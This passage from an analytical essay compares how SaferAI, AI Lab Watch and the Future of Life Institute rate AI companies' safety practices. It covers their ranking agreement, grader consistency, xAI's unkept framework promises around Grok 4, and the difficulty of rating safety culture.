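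Safety research helped Meta more in AI Lab Watch than in the FLI index. Meta's 28% for safety research in AI Lab Watch contributes 3.9 points, which is most of its total. FLI considers research as part of its existential safety domain, drawing partly on AI Lab Watch's list of publications, but its reviewers gave Meta only 0.33 in that domain, compared with 0.23 for xAI. That small lead adds less than 0.02 to Meta's overall score. The reviewers evidently weren't impressed by Meta's publications, and FLI advised the company to invest significantly more in safety research.

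The governance domain also helped xAI, and AI Lab Watch has no equivalent. Without this domain, xAI's average would be 1.11 and Meta's 1.10. The reviewers cut Meta's grade for lobbying against safety laws and for past retaliation against employees who raised concerns. They noted in xAI's favour that its chief executive, Elon Musk, had publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. xAI was also a public benefit corporation, which can legally pursue a social purpose alongside profit, but the reviewers saw no sign yet that this had led to meaningful safety governance.

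FLI's ranking of xAI above Meta depends on counting political conduct and legal form, while AI Lab Watch's reverse order depends on giving Meta's research substantial credit. Both choices are defensible, because lobbying can affect how safely the whole industry behaves and published research can help competitors make their models safer. But xAI's lead in governance came partly from its owner's opinion of one bill, which is weak evidence about how xAI tests or protects its models. On testing itself, FLI gave xAI a zero and Stein-Perlman gave it 1%. Both raters gave the two companies similar overall scores, far below those of the top three.

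### xAI's fall in 2026

FLI reversed the order of xAI and Meta between December 2025 and July 2026. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. xAI's earlier position was weaker than its rank suggests, because the companies from fourth place to eighth were within 0.19 of each other in December 2025. A small drop in score could have sent xAI to the bottom, but its score fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65.

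The 2026 edition was also the first for which xAI did not return FLI's survey, and the first for which Meta did. This probably had little direct effect on either company's overall score, because answering the survey is only one of ten criteria in information sharing. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, going from an A to an F on that criterion would lower a company's overall score by about 0.07, whereas xAI's fell by 0.52.

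Not answering the survey could have a larger indirect effect, because it leaves reviewers with less evidence about whistleblowing. Sixteen of the survey's questions cover that topic, and so do three of the four governance criteria. FLI admits that it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. xAI's grade fell most in governance, from D to F, and in information sharing, from C to D.

The survey alone doesn't explain the other companies' results. DeepSeek didn't answer it either time and fell from 1.02 to 0.47, a slightly larger drop than xAI's. Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, answered both times and still fell from 1.12 to 0.88. Meta completed the survey, but reviewers also credited it with a more detailed framework and more internal and external testing.

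The reviewers also gave reasons for xAI's low grades that were unrelated to the survey. One found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, which had no data on whether its models could automate AI research. xAI's framework named nobody with the authority to act when a model crossed a threshold, so the panel considered the thresholds effectively non-binding. Reviewers also cited reports that people had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material and fake nude images, including of minors. These reports are among the most serious evidence against any company in the index, but they can explain little of the fall. xAI already had an F (0.57) in current harms in December 2025, so a drop to zero there would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.1.

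## How far the rankings and the graders agree

SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and FLI all published ratings of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in July 2025, so that month gives the fairest comparison. This table uses the SaferAI percentages that TIME reported then. Stelling and colleagues later published figures that differ by up to two points, but the order of the five companies is the same.

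| Company | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (35%) | 1st (27%) | 1st (2.64) |
| OpenAI | 2nd (33%) | 3rd (17%) | 2nd (2.10) |
| Google DeepMind | 4th (20%) | 2nd (21%) | 3rd (1.76) |
| Meta | 3rd (22%) | 4th (5%) | 5th (1.06) |
| xAI | 5th (18%) | 5th (3%) | 4th (1.23) |

All three raters put the same company ahead in seven of the ten possible pairs of the five companies. They disagree on OpenAI versus Google DeepMind, Google DeepMind versus Meta, and Meta versus xAI.

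The rank correlation is 0.7 between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, 0.7 between SaferAI and FLI, and 0.8 between AI Lab Watch and FLI. Kendall's W measures agreement among all three rankings, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It is based on the sum of each company's places, which is 3 for Anthropic, 7 for OpenAI, 9 for Google DeepMind, 12 for Meta and 14 for xAI. Complete agreement would have produced totals of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, while disagreement pulls the totals towards their average of 9. The squared distances from 9 add up to 74, compared with 90 for complete agreement, so W is 74/90, or about 0.82.

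### How little five companies can establish

Three raters who ordered the companies at random would reach a W of 0.82 or more only about 1.5% of the time, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. Five companies are too few to settle the more important question of whether the raters can distinguish companies that aren't obviously far apart.

Four of the seven agreements are about Anthropic, which everyone puts first. Without Anthropic, W falls to 0.64 and the three correlations fall to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6.

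Small changes can also make the agreement look better. If SaferAI had scored Google DeepMind three percentage points higher, the company would have overtaken Meta, and both of SaferAI's correlations would have risen from 0.7 to 0.9. Adding a company that is easy to rank also raises the correlation. AI Lab Watch and FLI both put DeepSeek below the other five companies, and including it raises their correlation from 0.8 to 0.89, although they still disagree about the same two pairs.

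The safest conclusion from the table is that Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of Meta and xAI. All three raters agree, and the gaps are large: at least 11 percentage points for SaferAI, 12 for AI Lab Watch and 0.87 grade points for FLI.

### A comparison with sustainability ratings

The sustainability ratings that investors use, which score companies on environmental, social and governance performance, also disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six rating agencies and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.71 for each pair. The AI raters seem to agree more, but their figures come from only five companies with an undisputed leader, while the sustainability figures come from hundreds of companies.

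Berg and colleagues also divided the disagreement into three parts: scope (which topics an agency covers), weight (how much each topic counts) and measurement (how well an agency thinks a company does on a given topic). Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Readers can change the weights themselves, but that would resolve little of the disagreement, and they can't easily tell whose measurements are right.

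Five AI companies are too few for the same calculation, but we can look at why the ratings disagree about each disputed pair. They disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta mostly because of scope, since SaferAI reads only policies. They disagree about Meta and xAI partly because of scope and partly because of how much credit Meta's research deserves.

Outside raters disagree about how OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare mostly because they measure the companies differently. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) scored OpenAI higher in four domains and the two companies equally in information sharing. Google DeepMind led only in existential safety, by 0.1. Different weights can't plausibly explain the disagreement, because existential safety would have to make up about four-fifths of FLI's total score for Google DeepMind to tie with OpenAI.

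On AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind's lead comes mainly from safety research and planning. FLI considers both subjects under existential safety, where its reviewers' grades show almost no gap. The reviewers found every company's plans so inadequate that none scored above a D, which left little room to separate the companies. They still noticed differences in their comments. One called Google DeepMind's safety documentation "well thought out", and another noted that OpenAI had lost most of its safety researchers.

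### Evidence that the raters share

Agreement between raters is weaker evidence when they use each other's work. The grading sheets for the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index included SaferAI's marks for the five companies' policies and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. FLI says that by December 2025 it was using SaferAI's criteria, but its own panel did all the scoring. For the 2026 edition, SaferAI also gave FLI the evidence behind its assessment.

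This sharing doesn't explain the agreement in July 2025. If we remove the two domains that used the borrowed material, safety frameworks and existential safety, FLI's order of the five companies stays the same, and so do its correlations with the other two raters.

A more serious problem is that all three raters depend heavily on what companies publish. If they all mistake openness for safety, they will overrate the same companies, which will make their rankings agree more closely.

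Because FLI and SaferAI graded some of the same policies, their judgments can be roughly compared. In December 2025 FLI's panel scored Anthropic's framework at 2.65 and Google DeepMind's at 2.45, both a C+. SaferAI gave the same two policies 34% and 20%. Different weights for SaferAI's four dimensions can't explain why FLI's scores are so much closer together. Anthropic equals or beats Google DeepMind on all four, and the two would come out nearly level only if risk analysis counted for almost everything. FLI's reviewers must have judged some of the provisions differently than SaferAI did.

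SaferAI and Stelling and colleagues also reacted differently to Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework revision. Stelling and colleagues criticised the new version for vaguer thresholds and for letting the company justify a release by comparing its risks with competitors'. The new version also replaced three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function", and SaferAI's mark for having a committee to advise management on risk fell from 90% to 10%.

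FLI's panel raised the framework's score from 1.5 to 2.45, and a reviewer praised its new coverage of manipulation and misalignment. The revision contained both the improvements and the weaker wording, so the two groups apparently disagreed about which mattered more.

About half a point of Google DeepMind's rise probably came from a more generous panel, which had two new members, rather than from the revision. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores rose by 0.5 and 0.55 even though their frameworks had not changed, and DeepSeek, which had no framework in either edition, went from 0 to 0.55.

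### Would the graders give the same marks again?

With six to eight reviewers per edition, FLI has the best data for measuring grader consistency, but it keeps individual grades confidential. Outsiders can't tell whether a domain score of 2.0 came from three Cs or from an A, a C and an F. FLI could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers. It acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the grades consistent.

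At SaferAI, one researcher first graded risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another graded governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks, and the team made changes until few disagreements remained. This probably improved the marks, but the final agreement doesn't show how far the graders agreed before they talked. AI Lab Watch had only one grader, so it has no second set of marks to compare.

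A better check of whether graders agree is to have two people score every question separately, as Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index did in 2023. Its researchers scored ten AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, mostly about what the developers disclose. The two scores matched about 85% of the time before the scorers discussed their disagreements. Safety graders would probably agree less often, because they also judge quality.

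SaferAI's published marks allow a rough check of how consistently it grades the same policy. The Future of Life Institute reproduced SaferAI's risk identification marks from June 24, 2025, and Stelling and colleagues published a later set. Only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their policies in between, so any change in the other three companies' marks must come from how SaferAI graded them.

| Company | Risk identification, June 2025 | Risk identification, later |
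|---|---|---|
| Meta | 33% | 23% |
| Anthropic | 28% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 32% |

The order of the three companies reversed completely, although their policies stayed the same.

SaferAI had reorganised some criteria, but this explains little of the change. It merged the ones about finding unknown risks, which had contributed less than one point to any of these scores. Seven other criteria kept nearly the same titles, giving 21 marks across the three companies. Six of those marks stayed the same, twelve moved by one step on SaferAI's seven-step scale, and three moved by two.

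For example, Meta's mark for publishing risk models that cover all its risk areas fell from 90% to 50%. OpenAI's mark on the same criterion fell from 75% to 25%, but OpenAI gained more than it lost because SaferAI raised its marks for covering known risks and for justifying the risks it left out.

The governance marks changed much less. Thirteen criteria on decision-making, advice, audits and board committees produced 39 marks for the same three companies, of which 32 stayed the same and seven moved by one step. Graders presumably find it easier to agree on whether a policy names a risk officer than on whether it defines a method precisely. But different researchers did the initial scoring for risk identification and governance, so the difference may partly reflect who the graders were.

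One of the larger changes was in SaferAI's scores for policies that put development on hold until safeguards are adequate. The criterion had the same title both times, and neither Meta nor OpenAI had changed its policy, but Meta fell from 90% to 50% and OpenAI rose from 25% to 50%, which closed the 65-point gap between them. Anthropic stayed at 50%.

This is an imperfect retest because SaferAI may have changed the checklists behind the titles, and its graders could see their earlier marks and correct mistakes. The data don't show whether a changed mark was a well-reasoned correction or the result of inconsistent grading, but a single mark still doesn't deserve much weight.

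The totals are more reliable because many of the changes cancel out. Between the June sheet and the later paper, Anthropic's overall score fell by two points, OpenAI's by one and Meta's by five. But Meta's five-point drop is larger than its lead over Google DeepMind, which was four points in June, two in July and one in the paper.

### xAI's promises and the release of Grok 4

Consistent marks can still be poor evidence of how a company behaves, and xAI is the clearest example. In June 2025, SaferAI gave xAI's draft framework 90% for promising to share evaluation results, the same score as Anthropic and higher than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Weeks later, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card.

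SaferAI also gave the draft framework the highest mark of the five, 75%, for defining capability thresholds in numbers. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds, which xAI then dropped from its final framework. SaferAI had therefore rated xAI's policy highest on two subjects where the company soon failed to follow through.

SaferAI later gave xAI 25% for sharing evaluation results, based on the final framework. The new score reflected what xAI had done more accurately, but it came too late to warn anyone.

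FLI's evidence on how xAI tested Grok 3 predicted the company's behaviour with Grok 4 better than its promises did. FLI's reviewers had given xAI zero for risk assessment, based on Grok 3, and they finished grading before they could take Grok 4's release into account. By December xAI had published a model card, and its risk assessment score rose to 1.18. This is only one case, however, and a company can change its habits.

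Higher-scoring companies have also been slow to publish. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 in 2025 without sharing safety information. Siméon Campos of SaferAI told TIME this was an "egregious failure". By late June, FLI's grading sheet cited a Gemini 2.5 Pro model card with results on biology, cybersecurity and AI research. The sheet's entries on those tests cover the card's contents but not the delay in publishing it.

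A Google DeepMind spokesperson said in response to the July 2025 ratings that the company's safety work "extends well beyond what's captured". That may be true, but outsiders can't check unpublished work, while they can easily see when a model card is missing.

### Rating safety culture

FLI has warned in every edition since July 2025 that a focus on documentable practices may undervalue safety culture. One of its criteria covers whether employees feel able to report concerns. Reviewers judge this from leaders' behaviour, outside reports and past incidents, so they mostly learn about a company's culture after something has gone wrong in public.

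In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers had found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud on whistleblowing did not match their policies. The contrast was sharpest at Meta, whose whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well even though the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what someone may say about it.

The reviewers disagreed about what to do when there was no such evidence. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. A lack of complaints could mean that employees are content or that they are afraid to speak.

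SaferAI instead scores culture from the policy, using three criteria that cover the tone set by leaders, everyday attention to risk and freedom to speak up. xAI got 58%, the second-highest score of the twelve companies after Anthropic's 63%. Google DeepMind got 12% and Meta 3%. xAI earned its marks partly by writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", promising to protect whistleblowers and saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

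A year after xAI published that framework, FLI found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team, and the panel gave it an F for governance. xAI's culture may have worsened since then, but its high mark for culture was always weak evidence, since any company could add similar sentences to its policy. The mark has little effect on SaferAI's ranking, because culture makes up only 2.5% of the total. Anonymous staff surveys would be better evidence, but a company would have to let outsiders run them and publish the results.
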